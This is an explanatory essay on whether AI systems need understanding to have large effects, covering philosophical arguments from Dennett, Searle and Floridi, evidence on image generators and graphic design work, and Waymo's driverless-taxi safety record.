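# Whether AI must understand in order to have large economic and safety effects

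## What the two sides claim, and what "understanding" can mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds programs for work people ordinarily do by thinking, such as holding a conversation, steering a car or proving a theorem. Philosophers have argued since at least 1950 about whether such programs could understand what they are doing. A separate, more practical disagreement is about whether AI must understand in order to have large effects on the economy and on safety. One side holds that machines can change economies and endanger people through what they do, whether or not they understand any of it. The other holds that the largest effects will come only from a machine with general ability that can improve its own design, and that a machine could not have that ability without understanding.

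One side argues that an AI's effects depend on what it does, whether or not it understands. If a bakery owner types a sentence into a program and gets back a usable logo, a designer has lost a commission, whether the program grasped what a bakery is or merely combined shapes that tend to go together. Likewise, a program that drives can get its passengers home safely whether or not it understands driving. People on the other side can accept all of this. They answer that logos and taxi rides are minor compared with a machine that could do nearly any intellectual job, including designing better machines, and that nobody will get such a machine out of a program that has no idea what a bakery is.

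Some of the disagreement is about what counts as a "large effect". The term can mean an upheaval in one market, such as commercial illustration, a measurable change in a whole economy, or a transformation or catastrophe that alters how most people live or whether they live at all. Someone who says that AI-generated logos matter and someone who says that they are trivial may both be right, because they have different sizes of effect in mind.

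### Competence without comprehension

The first side's slogan, "competence without comprehension", comes from the American philosopher Daniel Dennett. Competence here means the ability to do a task successfully, judged by behaviour alone, and comprehension means understanding. Competence is narrow when it covers one task or a small family of tasks under familiar conditions. It is robust when it persists under new and difficult conditions, and general when it is robust across most kinds of task, including ones the system was not trained on.

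Dennett took the title of *Darwin's "Strange Inversion of Reasoning"* (2009) from a critic named MacKenzie, who complained in 1868 that on Darwin's theory one can make a perfect and beautiful machine without knowing how to make it. MacKenzie thought this absurd, but Dennett thinks it is exactly right, and the best idea anyone ever had. Organisms vary, some variants leave more offspring than others, and after enough generations there are eyes and wings, though nobody at any stage knew how to make them. The larva of the caddis fly builds a sieve for catching food that works much like a lobster trap. There are good reasons for the shape of both. People who make lobster traps mostly know those reasons, but neither the larva nor anything else has ever had the reasons for the sieve's shape in mind. Similarly, a cuckoo chick gets more food by pushing its host's eggs out of the nest, and it can do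 this without any idea of what it is for.

Dennett finds the same inversion in the work of the mathematician Alan Turing. "Computer" was once a job title held by hundreds of people, many of them women with degrees, who did calculations for scientists and engineers. They knew what arithmetic was, but Turing saw that they did not need to. He broke calculation down into steps that depend only on the symbol in front of the worker and the worker's state at that moment. A machine can carry out such steps perfectly without knowing anything about numbers.

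Dennett (2015) made the economic point in *The Singularity*, remarking that only a fool would now do large sums with pencil and paper. He applied the same reasoning to Watson, IBM's question-answering system. If Watson turned out to diagnose illness better than doctors do, they would be obliged to use it, and whether it really thinks would be "beside the point". The danger that worried him was "basically clueless machines being ceded authority far beyond their competence", and he thought people find it very hard to keep the limits of such useful machines in mind. The idea that AI will surpass its makers and take over struck him as an urban legend.

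Dennett thought that comprehension came in degrees and that nature had built it out of competences, so he did not see it as a separate ingredient that machines must always lack. He therefore does not belong wholly to the first side, though people often quote him as if he did. A living cell is made up of trillions of protein machines, none of which is alive or understands anything, and Dennett asks why comprehension should be the only power that has to be present at every level. He considers computing devices undeniable examples of partial comprehension, and thinks that as they become more competent, it gets harder to believe that they comprehend nothing. *From Bacteria to Bach and Back by Daniel Dennett*, a review in Philosophy Now, quotes his later and stronger statement that uncomprehending competences compound over time into systems that are ever more competent "and hence comprehending".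 This gives the second side some support, because if Dennett is right, a machine competent enough at enough things would comprehend. Anyone who cites the slogan to show that machines will never understand is misreading him.

### The Chinese room, and agency without intelligence

The philosopher John Searle denies that computers understand even to a small degree. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and rules in English that tell him which shapes to hand out in response to which shapes come in. Unknown to him, the incoming shapes are a story and questions about it, and his replies are as good as a native speaker's, yet he does not understand a word. Searle argues that a computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so it does not understand either. He says he understands German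 a little, but insists that the computer's understanding of its stories is zero.

The best-known objection, the systems reply, holds that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stock of symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise everything and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still would not know what the symbols mean. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* lists Dennett among those who made the systems reply. It also reports a response to Searle, that the man who has memorised the rules may have two minds, and only the second knows Chinese. It adds that Searle later stated his conclusion in terms of consciousness, a step the original argument does not directly support.

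The people outside the room cannot, by stipulation, tell the man's answers from a native speaker's. If they are running a telephone helpline for Chinese customers, it works whether or not he understands Chinese. Searle accepted computers as tools for studying the mind, and nothing in the thought experiment implies that they can't be useful in other ways, though he later used the same reasoning to argue against fears of superintelligence. But Searle assumes in the experiment that a rulebook could make its user fully competent. People on the second side of the dispute can doubt that, at least for jobs harder than answering questions about a story.

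The Italian philosopher Luciano Floridi thinks Searle was right, and argues that AI can nonetheless act successfully in the world. Floridi (2023), in *AI as Agency Without Intelligence*, discusses large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn statistical patterns from vast quantities of text and use them to produce new text. With these systems, he writes, "we have liberated agency from intelligence", whereas people had always assumed that acting successfully took some intelligence. His definition of agency is fairly undemanding, requiring only that something can make a difference and learn to make a better one. A wave changes the beach but cannot learn to do it better, whereas a language model can improve its behaviour and, he thinks, can do so without understanding anything.

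In an interview with Public Seminar (2025), Floridi illustrated how this could be. Imagine a machine assembling a million-piece jigsaw on a transparent screen between you and it. From your side, a Raphael fresco slowly appears, and it is hard not to think that whoever is placing the pieces knows which blue is sky. From the machine's side, every piece is white, so it can use only their shapes, fitting them together through an enormous amount of trial and refinement. Floridi made the same point with a visitor who finds clean dishes in his kitchen. The visitor cannot tell whether Floridi or the dishwasher cleaned them, and should infer nothing about the process from the result.

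Floridi holds a very pure version of the competence view. He says that language models do not understand and are no step towards the AI of science fiction, but in the same article he calls their likely effects "enormous", with some jobs disappearing and many others needing to be rethought. He also thought the models were brittle. In his examples from early 2023, a chatbot could not work out the name of Laura's mother's only daughter, and a factual mistake in a demonstration of Google's Bard cut more than $100 billion from the company's market value. He expected individual blunders like the one about Laura to disappear as the systems improved. The Bard episode is odd evidence of brittleness, since it also shows a machine having a very large effect by getting something wrong.

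Maud van Lier, a philosopher at Konstanz, objected the same year in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*. She notes that Floridi himself advises users to find the right prompt, check the result and know what to correct. The user and the model therefore produce a meaningful text together, and the user understands what makes it meaningful. For this reason, van Lier denies that anyone has "at present" separated successful action from intelligence. The qualification matters because a year later, in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024) argued that a combination of newer designs could amount to artificial agency. Her objection is strong when someone reads and corrects every draft, but it weakens as the model does more of the work alone.

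### LOOK-UP and EQUATION

The word "understand" has no settled meaning, though everyone so far has used it as if it did. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun both helped to create the kind of AI now in use. Hinton says that today's language models understand language in the way people do. LeCun says that current systems do not understand the world and are not as smart as a house cat. Neither is likely to have missed some fact about how the programs work. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, cites both men and suggests that such disputes often come more from different assumptions about what understanding requires than from disagreement over the evidence.

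*Machine understanding* (2026), by Chen, Grimm and colleagues, is the most careful attempt to sort out those assumptions. Its authors, two cognitive scientists, a philosopher and a computer scientist, begin by insisting that a question about understanding name both the system and what it is supposed to understand. The system might be a trained model, a model with internet access, or a model and the person prompting it together. Van Lier proposes the last option, and the systems reply similarly attributes understanding to a whole system rather than to one part of it. The paper then describes two imaginary programs that each predict how far a dropped object will fall in a given time.

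The first program, LOOK-UP, is a table of observations that lists how many metres an object has fallen after one second, two seconds, and so on. The second, EQUATION, calculates d = 0.5 × g × t², where d is the distance fallen, t is the time, and g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second per second. On one test, LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right and EQUATION gets 76%, because its formula leaves out air resistance, which slows real falling objects. Chen and colleagues invent two scientists who disagree about the result. Dr Benchmark goes by the scores and says that LOOK-UP understands falling objects better, while Dr Decode looks at how the programs work and says that EQUATION does.

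Now suppose the table holds only whole seconds and someone asks about 2.5 seconds. EQUATION squares 2.5 to get 6.25, multiplies by half of 9.8, and returns 30.6 metres. LOOK-UP has entries for two seconds (roughly 19.6 metres, if the air makes little difference) and three seconds (roughly 44.1), but nothing in between. It either returns no answer or returns one of the neighbouring entries, which is wrong by at least eleven metres. On a test made up entirely of half-seconds, its score would fall from 83% to zero. Researchers call this kind of change in the questions a distribution shift, meaning a difference between the situations that shaped a system and those in which it is used. LOOK-UP's 83% depended on the questions people asked as well as on the table.

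A programmer could patch the table to average neighbouring entries. It would then give 31.9 metres for 2.5 seconds, which is about a metre too far but good enough for many purposes. The patch adds the assumption that distance grows evenly with time between entries. This is false, because falling objects speed up, but the assumption is the beginning of a model. A supporter of Dennett's idea of partial comprehension could cite the patched table as a very small case of it.

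EQUATION also has limits. For a skydiver after a minute of free fall, it returns 17.6 kilometres, which is several times too far because air resistance stops a skydiver from speeding up after about 15 seconds. Perhaps EQUATION understands only how objects fall in a vacuum. Chen and colleagues raise this as a general problem, since any finite set of successes leaves room for argument about which ability produced them.

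### Four things one might require

Dr Decode relies on a *model-based* account, on which a system understands a subject if it has an internal model that captures how the parts of the subject depend on one another. EQUATION passes this test because the dependence of distance on time is written into it, while LOOK-UP fails even on the questions it answers correctly. The test is harder to apply to systems less transparent than a one-line formula. Evidence about what is inside a large AI system is usually indirect, and research on language models has so far found coherent internal models in some cases and incoherent ones in others. The system must also be able to use its internal model. We would hesitate to say that someone understands Newton's law of gravitation if the law were recorded in their brain but they regularly misapplied it.

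That hesitation leads towards *ability-based* accounts, on which understanding is the ability to predict, explain, say what would have happened if things had been different, and cope with new cases. What goes on inside is irrelevant. Dr Benchmark holds a crude version, in which the test score alone decides whether a system understands. A better version gives weight to new cases, and EQUATION comes out ahead here too, because it can deal with 2.5 seconds. The weakness of these accounts is that performance can mislead. Models do very well on popular tests and then do worse when the data change slightly, and a score becomes a poor guide to ability once developers start training for it.

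Chen and colleagues describe two further requirements that could be added to either account. The first concerns history. An image classifier's output "class 949" is about strawberries because people once labelled pictures of strawberries with that number. LOOK-UP meets this requirement fairly well if its entries are real measurements of falling objects, although what it could then be said to understand is narrow and certainly doesn't include gravity. The second requirement is experience. A mother who tells her thirteen-year-old daughter that she does not know what love is means that the girl has not felt it, even if she can define the word. If understanding requires such experience, then the Chinese speaker has something that the man in the room lacks, but neither LOOK-UP nor EQUATION is a candidate, and there is no generally accepted way to measure experience in a machine.

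The dispute about AI's effects mostly involves three of these ideas. In the model-based sense, a system understands something if it has the internal model. In the ability-based sense, it understands if it can predict, explain and handle new cases, whatever goes on inside it. In the conscious sense, understanding includes the subjective experience of grasping a meaning, which is roughly what Searle came to care about. A system might understand in the first two senses without having this experience.

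Chen and colleagues do not take sides, but they offer some support to each. They write that, insofar as AI systems are tools, performance might matter most, with understanding a means to it. They also say that one reason to define machine understanding is to have a road map towards machine intelligence.

### The two arguments

The competence side's argument has three premises:

1. The effects of an AI system depend on what it does under the conditions in which people use it.
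2. AI systems can do many weighty tasks well enough without understanding.
3. People can arrange the conditions of use, and check the outputs, so that this is enough.

The conclusion is that AI can have large effects without understanding. "Large" here means at least upheaval in particular markets, and perhaps a visible change in whole economies.

Premise 1 covers harm as well as profit. Quanta Magazine (2021) described one study in which Watson proposed unsafe treatments and another in which Google's translation system made serious mistakes with medical instructions. The author complained that AI lacks understanding of the world. Someone on the competence side could agree and still reply that the patients were at risk because of the systems' outputs.

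The first half of premise 3 is that people arrange the conditions in which a machine works. A dishwasher cleans dishes without knowing what a dish is because engineers built a sealed box around the spray and people load the racks in a certain way. Floridi has long argued that society is doing something similar on a larger scale. In *Enveloping the World* (2013), a lecture recorded by the Oxford Internet Institute, he spoke of robots "enveloping" the environment, so that the surroundings come to suit the machines. The second half of the premise is that the output is checked. If a person reads the output and rejects what is bad, the process still involves understanding and van Lier's objection applies. The check may instead be automatic, like the suite of tests that a programmer runs on new code. Someone had to understand the problem to write the tests, but running them requires no understanding.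 Premise 3 is needed only for useful effects. A system can do plenty of damage when nobody has arranged the conditions or checked the output, which is more or less the danger Dennett described.

The comprehension side's argument runs:

1. The largest effects need general competence, including competence at AI research.
2. General competence needs understanding.
3. Gains in understanding lead on to general competence.

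The conclusion is that if the largest effects (transformation or catastrophe) happen, they will come through machines that understand. Premise 1 mentions AI research separately because of self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the next round. One could accept premise 2 and reject premise 3, though the two are easy to confuse. Understanding might be necessary for general competence, but a machine that understands might still fall far short of it.

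The strength of premise 2 depends on the sense of "understanding". In the ability-based sense, it is close to true by definition, since handling new cases is part of general competence. In the model-based sense, it is an engineering prediction that no stock of separate entries, however large, will cover most kinds of task, and that a machine will need something more like EQUATION inside it. In the conscious sense, it means that a machine could not be generally competent without having experiences, which is a stronger claim than the comprehension side needs. The strength of the competence side's second premise also depends on the sense. That premise is easiest to defend if "understanding" means conscious understanding, and hardest if it means the ability-based kind and the task keeps producing new cases.

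People who accept the comprehension side's premises can still make opposite forecasts, because they disagree about today's machines. Some think that present systems do not understand and that present methods will not change this, so they infer that no transformation is coming. A few also infer that AI will matter little, which requires them to count upheavals in single markets, or even a visible change in a whole economy, as little. People in this group cite remarks like LeCun's about the house cat, though he was talking about how smart the systems are, not about their effect on jobs.

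Others think that the systems already understand a good deal and are quickly understanding more, and they infer that AI will soon matter enormously. Hinton's view of language models fits here, as does the forecast of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* (2025) quotes him as saying that artificial general intelligence, able to do any cognitive task a person can, will arrive "relatively soon". For both groups, a test showing that a model only appears to understand some subject would count as evidence about how near the transformation is. Someone on the competence side would first ask whether this affects the job people are using the model for.

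## Image generators and the market for graphic design

Text-to-image systems generate pictures from written descriptions, so a bakery owner can get a logo by typing a sentence. DALL-E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion all reached the public in 2022, and economists have had several years to study their effect on designers. The case supports the view that AI can have large effects through competence without understanding, because people used these systems even though they made many mistakes that a person who understood the request would not make.

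### How noise becomes a logo

Stable Diffusion learned from an enormous collection of captioned pictures. A training program takes one of the pictures and adds a known amount of random noise, which looks like television static. A neural network, which is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, then estimates the noise from the noisy picture and its caption. The program compares the estimate with the noise it added and adjusts the network's numbers to make the next estimate slightly better. Eventually the network estimates the noise fairly well at every level, from light speckling to almost pure static.

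To make a new picture, the system starts with pure static. The network estimates the noise as if there were a picture underneath, the system subtracts part of that estimate, and the network makes a new estimate from what remains. A few dozen rounds of this produce a clean picture. The early rounds mostly settle the layout, and the later ones fill in edges and texture. Different starting static leads to a different picture, so the owner can generate as many logos as they want from one sentence.

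The owner's sentence steers every round. A separate network turns the words into lists of numbers, which the denoising network takes in along with the noisy picture. Most systems of this type also exaggerate the effect of the words. The network makes one estimate with the sentence and one without it, and the system combines them:

estimate used = estimate without + w × (estimate with − estimate without)

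The user or developer chooses w, which is often around 7. If the two estimates at some point in the picture are 0.24 with the sentence and 0.20 without, the system uses 0.20 + 7 × 0.04 = 0.48. This pushes the picture hard towards whatever distinguishes pictures captioned "bakery logo" from pictures in general. Some newer generators, including the one OpenAI built into GPT-4o in 2025, instead produce a picture piece by piece, much as a language model produces text.

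There is some evidence that image generators understand scenes in the model-based sense. *Beyond Surface Statistics* (Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2023) found that Stable Diffusion's internal activity encodes how far away things are and which object stands in front, although nobody had given it information about depth. It does so in early rounds, when a person would still see mostly static, and altering the activity alters the scene. So the system has something like a model of how a scene fits together, but not of the particular bakery in the brief. It has no information about who the customers are or whether the rival across the road already uses a wheatsheaf, unless the owner types it in.

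Early systems also often failed to follow the owner's prompt. Conwell and Ullman (2022) gave DALL-E 2 simple relations to draw, such as one object on or under another, and asked 169 people to judge the results. Only about 22% of the pictures matched the request. Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt (2023) automated this sort of test in *GenEval*, which uses object-detection software to check each picture. A 2023 version of Stable Diffusion drew the right number of objects 39% of the time and put one object on the correct side of another 15% of the time. When Yan, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran the same test on GPT-4o, it scored about 85% on counting and 75% on position. Arguments that rely on generators being unable to count are therefore likely to become outdated quickly.

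Negation was difficult for a slightly different reason. Captions rarely list what a picture lacks, so the early systems learned far more about "wheat" than about "without", and a request for a bakery logo without wheat was quite likely to produce wheat. Developers worked around this by giving users a separate box for things they didn't want. The words in the box go into the "estimate without" part of the formula, which pushes the picture away from them. The owner gets a logo with no wheat, though the system is no better at handling the word "without".

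### What happened to designers' work

Economists looked early at freelance websites, where clients hire people for short jobs and can stop hiring them at short notice. *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024) uses the work histories of about 81,000 freelancers on Upwork, one of the largest of these sites. It compares freelancers who offered design, image editing or art with those in occupations that image generators barely affect, before and after the release of DALL-E 2 in April 2022. The method, difference-in-differences, subtracts one group's change from the other's to remove the effect of anything that influenced both equally. The designers' monthly jobs fell by 2.1% and their earnings by 5.2%, relative to the comparison group.

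The method assumes that the two groups would have moved in parallel without the generators. They did so before the generators appeared, but the data start in January 2022, which leaves only a few months to check. In *Is generative AI a job killer?*, a summary for Brookings, Hui and Reshef add that the declines were still growing when the data ended.

Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025), in *Who is AI replacing?*, found a much larger effect on another large platform. Within a year of the generators' release, job posts for image work had fallen by 17% relative to posts for data entry, audio and video work. ChatGPT came out during that year and could have affected the result, but in an earlier draft they estimated a fall of about 13% before its release.

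The gap between 2% and 17% arises partly because Demirci and colleagues counted jobs that clients advertised, while Hui and colleagues counted jobs that freelancers won. Hui and colleagues could see only freelancers who still had active profiles in April 2023, so their data omitted anyone who had already left. The size of the drop also depends on the comparison group. The draft's averages imply that graphic design posts fell by only about 10% relative to data entry alone, because data entry was shrinking too. Graphic design's share of all posts rose from 22% to 24%.

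Liu and colleagues (2023), however, saw little change in image work when they grouped freelance jobs by required skills in *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI*. They suggested that the generators of the time were not powerful or general enough to affect many jobs. *AI-Driven Transformation of Digital Platform Work* (2026), a later paper on freelancers in Kenya, notes that this result conflicts with that of Hui and colleagues and treats the conflict as a sign of how hard such effects are to measure. On balance, the early evidence favours a real fall in demand, though its size is uncertain.

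The market for pictures can grow even when demand for designers falls. In October 2022 hackers stole and released NovelAI's image generator, which drew only anime. Until then, people in China had had almost no access to such tools. *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (Zhang, Yuan and Xiong, 2023) compares commissions for anime characters with commissions for wallpaper on a leading Chinese art platform. It reports that the average price of the anime work fell by 64%, while orders rose by 121% and revenue by 56%.

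Those figures can't all be ordinary percentages, since 121% more orders at a price 64% lower would reduce revenue by a fifth. They are consistent if they are changes in logarithms, which are common in such comparisons. In that case the price fell by about 47%, orders more than tripled and revenue rose by about 75%. Either way, pictures became much cheaper and people bought many more. The extra orders came mainly from individuals buying cheap pictures for personal use, and commercial orders hardly changed. Artists who had joined before the leak won 97% of the orders after it, so newcomers with a free generator did not displace them in the first few months.

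Established artists did less well in stock images, the ready-made pictures that businesses and journalists license. In December 2022, one large marketplace began to accept AI-made pictures if sellers labelled them, but it kept them out of some categories because of legal worries about brand names. Those categories serve as the comparison group. *Generative AI & Creative Goods* (Goldberg, 2026) reports that total sales rose by 82%, while sales of pictures made without AI fell by 28% and the number of artists making them fell by 29%. An earlier version of the study, *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025), put the rise in total sales at 39%, so its exact size is not settled. Customers often preferred the AI-made pictures, and price was not the reason, because the marketplace charges the same for every picture.

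Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, studied Pixiv, a site for anime and manga art, after the launch of a prominent image generator. Illustrators posted noticeably less. Comic artists were less affected, because a comic needs the same style across its panels, and a generator that can make one excellent picture may still be unable to make many that match.

The evidence on designers in ordinary employment is less clear. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 211,890 graphic designers in May 2022. Its later figures, compiled in Adobe's *The economic state of creative professions* (2026), show 214,260 in May 2024 and 197,830 a year later, a drop of 7.7%. Median pay rose 2.7% over that year to $62,960, roughly flat after inflation. These counts exclude the self-employed, whom the freelance studies cover.

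The counts also don't show that AI caused the drop. California has lost about 14% of its creative jobs since late 2022, but Otis College's *Creative Disruption* (2026) says AI is not the reason. *Creative work in the age of generative AI*, an article on American artists' pay from the Association for Cultural Economics International, found no early collapse in earnings in the occupations most exposed to AI, and ambiguous evidence on employment. Adobe, which sells image-making tools and so has a stake in the answer, reports in *How AI Is Redistributing Creative Work* (2026) that postings for creative professionals rose over a recent six-month period.

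*Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) draws on interviews with 30 freelancers in Bangladesh. Ten of the eleven who worked in design and media were using AI. One, Mostafizur Rahman, said that a logo that used to take three to five days now takes at most 15 minutes, and that many people are losing their jobs as a result. Overall, image generators have upended some markets for pictures and may be starting to do the same to design employment.

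### Why a bad picture costs so little

Clients turned to image generators even though, in 2022, these systems got most spatial instructions wrong. A client can spot a bad picture at once and ask for another, so the bad one is never used.

Suppose one picture in five is usable. NovelAI's basic subscription in 2022 cost $10 for about 200 pictures, or five cents each. Looking at a picture also costs something. If the owner spends ten seconds on each and values her time at $27.88 an hour, which was the median wage of an American graphic designer that year, each look costs about eight cents. The expected cost of a usable picture is then

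(cost of making one + cost of looking at it) ÷ share that are usable = (5 + 8) ÷ 0.2 = 65 cents.

Twenty pictures would cost her $2.60 and give her about a 99% chance of getting at least one she could use. An hour of a designer's time at the median wage costs more than ten times as much, before the designer adds anything for overheads or profit. At 13 cents a picture, the generator's success rate could fall to about one usable picture in 214 before a usable picture cost as much, on average, as that hour.

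Van Lier objects to Floridi that a person who prompts and checks a machine supplies the understanding herself. This is true of the bakery owner, but it does not protect the designer's income. Although the owner could not have drawn the logo, she can recognise one she likes in a few seconds, and that judgement replaces a skill the designer took years to learn.

The calculation assumes that another try might succeed. If the generator cannot keep a character's face the same across a comic, the usable share is close to zero and asking again wastes money. The calculation also assumes that the client can spot a bad picture. She may not notice that her logo closely resembles another company's, or that it turns into a smudge when printed on a receipt.

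*A Model for Understanding the Evolving Role of Graphic Designers* makes a similar point by comparing a professional's training to a filter. It rejects results that are illegible or carry the wrong message, whereas an amateur lets nearly everything through. This idea has limited experimental support. In *Expertise elevates AI usage* (2025), artists and laypeople used the same image generator to copy a picture and then to make one as different from it as they could. The artists did slightly better at both.

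### What if the client has asked for the wrong thing?

Designers say that much of their work is finding out what the client needs, and that clients often don't know. This is a better reply than saying they are good at choosing pictures. Info Design Lab's *The Brief Always Arrives Wrong* gives the example of a hospital that asked for signs because outpatients kept getting lost. A designer walked round the building with first-time visitors, watched where they hesitated, and found that the main trouble was the reception desk, which was hidden from the entrance by a column. The most useful thing the designer did was talk to facilities management, who made a modest structural change.

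If the hospital had used a generator instead, the managers could have had twenty sets of signs by lunchtime and picked a handsome one, but patients would have kept getting lost, even if every picture was exactly what the managers had requested. Choosing among pictures removes the ones that look wrong to the client, so it doesn't help when the client is wrong about the problem. The competence side's third premise, that people can check the outputs well enough, fails here because no one checking them understands the building.

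The essay also argues that cheaper production has tended to create more design work. When digital layout arrived in the early 1990s, clients found that changes were cheap and asked for more. This may be right, but according to a note in the essay, nobody has studied the pattern rigorously over time.

The strength of this reply depends on how many design jobs resemble the hospital's. A bakery owner who asks for a picture of a loaf for her van probably does need a picture of a loaf. In much freelance work, someone else has likewise decided what to make before the designer is involved. Hui and colleagues found that better records or higher rates did not protect freelancers from the generators, and that freelancers who had them may even have lost more work. This is evidence against the idea that being good is enough. It is weaker evidence about the hospital designer, because Upwork jobs are mostly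 small and already specify the deliverable.

Machines may also become able to work out what a client needs. Andrew Shea, who teaches at Parsons School of Design, agrees in It's Nice That's *No shortcuts* (2026) that judgement now matters more than execution. But he warns that AI now produces ideas too, which he says no earlier design tool did. A chatbot can interview the bakery owner about her customers before any picture exists. It would have had more trouble with the hospital, because the managers had not noticed the problem and so could not have described it. Shea also worries about beginners, who used to acquire judgement by carrying out other people's ideas. If generators take over that work, the profession could have too few designers with good judgement, even while clients are willing to pay for it.

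Pay could help answer the question, but designers have usually sold the investigation and the artwork together, so a falling fee does not show which part has lost value. If clients start to buy the investigation separately, and its price holds while the price of artwork collapses, the designers are right. Since 2015, median pay after inflation has risen 17.8% for web and digital interface designers, whose job includes testing how layouts work, and fallen 1.2% for graphic designers. That fits the designers' account, but the comparison begins seven years before the generators appeared, and the two jobs differ in many other ways.

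A trial would be more convincing. Researchers could take a few dozen organisations with problems like the hospital's and randomly assign each to use a generator alone, a generator with a chatbot that questions the client, or a designer free to use both. They would then need to count how many patients get lost rather than ask managers whether they like the signs, since managers might like signs that don't help patients.

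## Driverless cars

Driving is a harder test than graphic design of whether a machine can manage without understanding, because a bad turn, unlike a bad logo, can't be redone. For years people cited driving as a job that a machine without understanding could not do. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. According to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), by September 2026 the company had about 4,000 cars in more than ten American cities and was selling over 500,000 rides a week. The cars' overall safety record supports the competence side, but their oddest mistakes look much like the ones the comprehension side predicted.

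### The barrier of meaning

The best-known prediction of this kind is in computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's *Artificial Intelligence Hits the Barrier of Meaning* (2019), first published in the New York Times in 2018. The article takes up the mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota's question of whether AI would ever "crash the barrier of meaning". Mitchell argued that people cope with unfamiliar situations because they have common sense about how objects behave and what other people are likely to do. The AI of the time relied on shallow features that correlated with the right answers in its training data, so small changes could defeat it. Her phone transcribed "the bareheaded man" as "the bear headed man". Vision programs that could name the objects in a living room got some of them wrong after researchers pasted a small elephant into the picture. Similarly, a self-driving car might miss a pedestrian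 in unusual light, even if no one was trying to fool it. Mitchell doubted that bigger networks and more data would fix this, and feared that people would trust such systems too much.

*On Crashing the Barrier of Meaning in AI* (Mitchell, 2020) reports on a workshop where thirty researchers listed what accompanies understanding in people and animals. The list includes models of cause and effect, the ability to apply knowledge in new situations, and metacognition, the ability to model one's own thinking, which lets an animal notice that it needs more information. All of these are useful for driving. *AI's challenge of understanding the world* (Mitchell, 2023) describes a Tesla owner whose self-driving system kept braking hard at one spot for no apparent reason. He then noticed a billboard with a picture of a sheriff holding up a stop sign. Most drivers would ignore that sign even if they had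 never learned a rule about billboards.

### How the taxi drives

Many times a second, a driverless taxi's software identifies what is around the car, predicts what other road users will do, and chooses a path.

The first step uses cameras, radar and lidar, which fires pulses of laser light and times the reflections. If a pulse comes back after 200 billionths of a second, the light has travelled 60 metres, so the object that reflected it is 30 metres away. Neural networks turn the readings into a list of nearby objects, each with a type, a position and a speed. The software also locates the car by matching the readings to a detailed map of lanes, kerbs, signs and traffic lights that the company made in advance. This is much more precise than satellite navigation.

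Other networks, trained on recordings of traffic, then estimate several paths that each road user might take over the next few seconds, and how likely each path is. Suppose a cyclist is approaching a parked van, and the networks estimate a 30% chance that she will swing out in front of the taxi. If the taxi keeps its speed, perhaps one such swerve in twenty would end in a collision. A planner that assigns a penalty of 1,000 to a collision and 1 to each second of delay gives this option an expected penalty of 0.3 × 0.05 × 1,000 = 15. Slowing down adds about two seconds of delay and removes nearly all the risk, for a penalty of about 2, so the planner slows the car. These numbers are invented, and a real planner takes many more things into account, including the law and the passenger's comfort.

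This is some evidence of understanding in the model-based sense, though only of traffic. The forecast for the cyclist depends on the van, as it should, but this does not require any idea of why cyclists avoid riding into vans.

When the software cannot work out what the car is facing, it can send a question to a person in a remote office. Waymo says these staff provide context in unusual situations while the car still drives itself. Van Lier's point that a chatbot's user supplies the understanding also applies here, but only occasionally, when the software requests help. Requesting help is a limited form of the metacognition on the workshop's list.

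### Enveloping

Floridi calls adapting the surroundings to suit a machine "enveloping". The term comes from industrial robotics, where a robot's envelope is the space within which it can work. He thinks that people often do this without planning to, and that driverless vehicles get around more easily than they used to because of enveloping, not because they have become intelligent.

Much about Waymo fits this description. According to analysts cited by Quartz (2026), the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) explains that Waymo starts in a new city with human drivers, who map the streets and test the cars. The cities in its safety figures get hardly any snow. A map could even deal with Mitchell's billboard. If the map shows no stop sign at that spot, the software has a reason to discount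 the one in the camera image, even if nobody has taught it what a picture is.

But a police officer may hold up a real stop sign where the map shows none. A car that relied on the map couldn't distinguish the officer from the sheriff on the billboard and would ignore both.

Enveloping explains why Waymo can operate at all better than it explains why its cars crash less often than human drivers. People drive on the same streets, with the same lane markings and traffic lights, and the usual safety comparisons count only human driving in the same areas. Those streets still have children, cyclists and drivers who run red lights. Dishwasher engineers have a much easier task because they can close the machine off from its surroundings.

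### The safety record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. They were in 0.67 crashes involving an injury per million miles, regardless of fault. Waymo puts the rate for human drivers at 3.77, so its own is 82% lower. Its cars were in three crashes involving a serious injury or death, 95% fewer than the roughly 58 implied by the human rate.

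The human figure, or benchmark, starts from crashes that police recorded in the same counties, leaving out freeways. Waymo's researchers increase the injury figure because about 32% of injury crashes never reach the police, and they give more weight to the districts where the taxis drive most. They set out the method in peer-reviewed papers. Kusano and colleagues (2024) found 80% fewer injury crashes over the first 7.1 million miles, and in 2025 they divided the crashes over 56.7 million miles into eleven types. The newest counts for the main types are:

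| Crashes with an injury | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94–98% |
| One vehicle into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36–58% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% | 90–99.7% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63–92% |
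| All types | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

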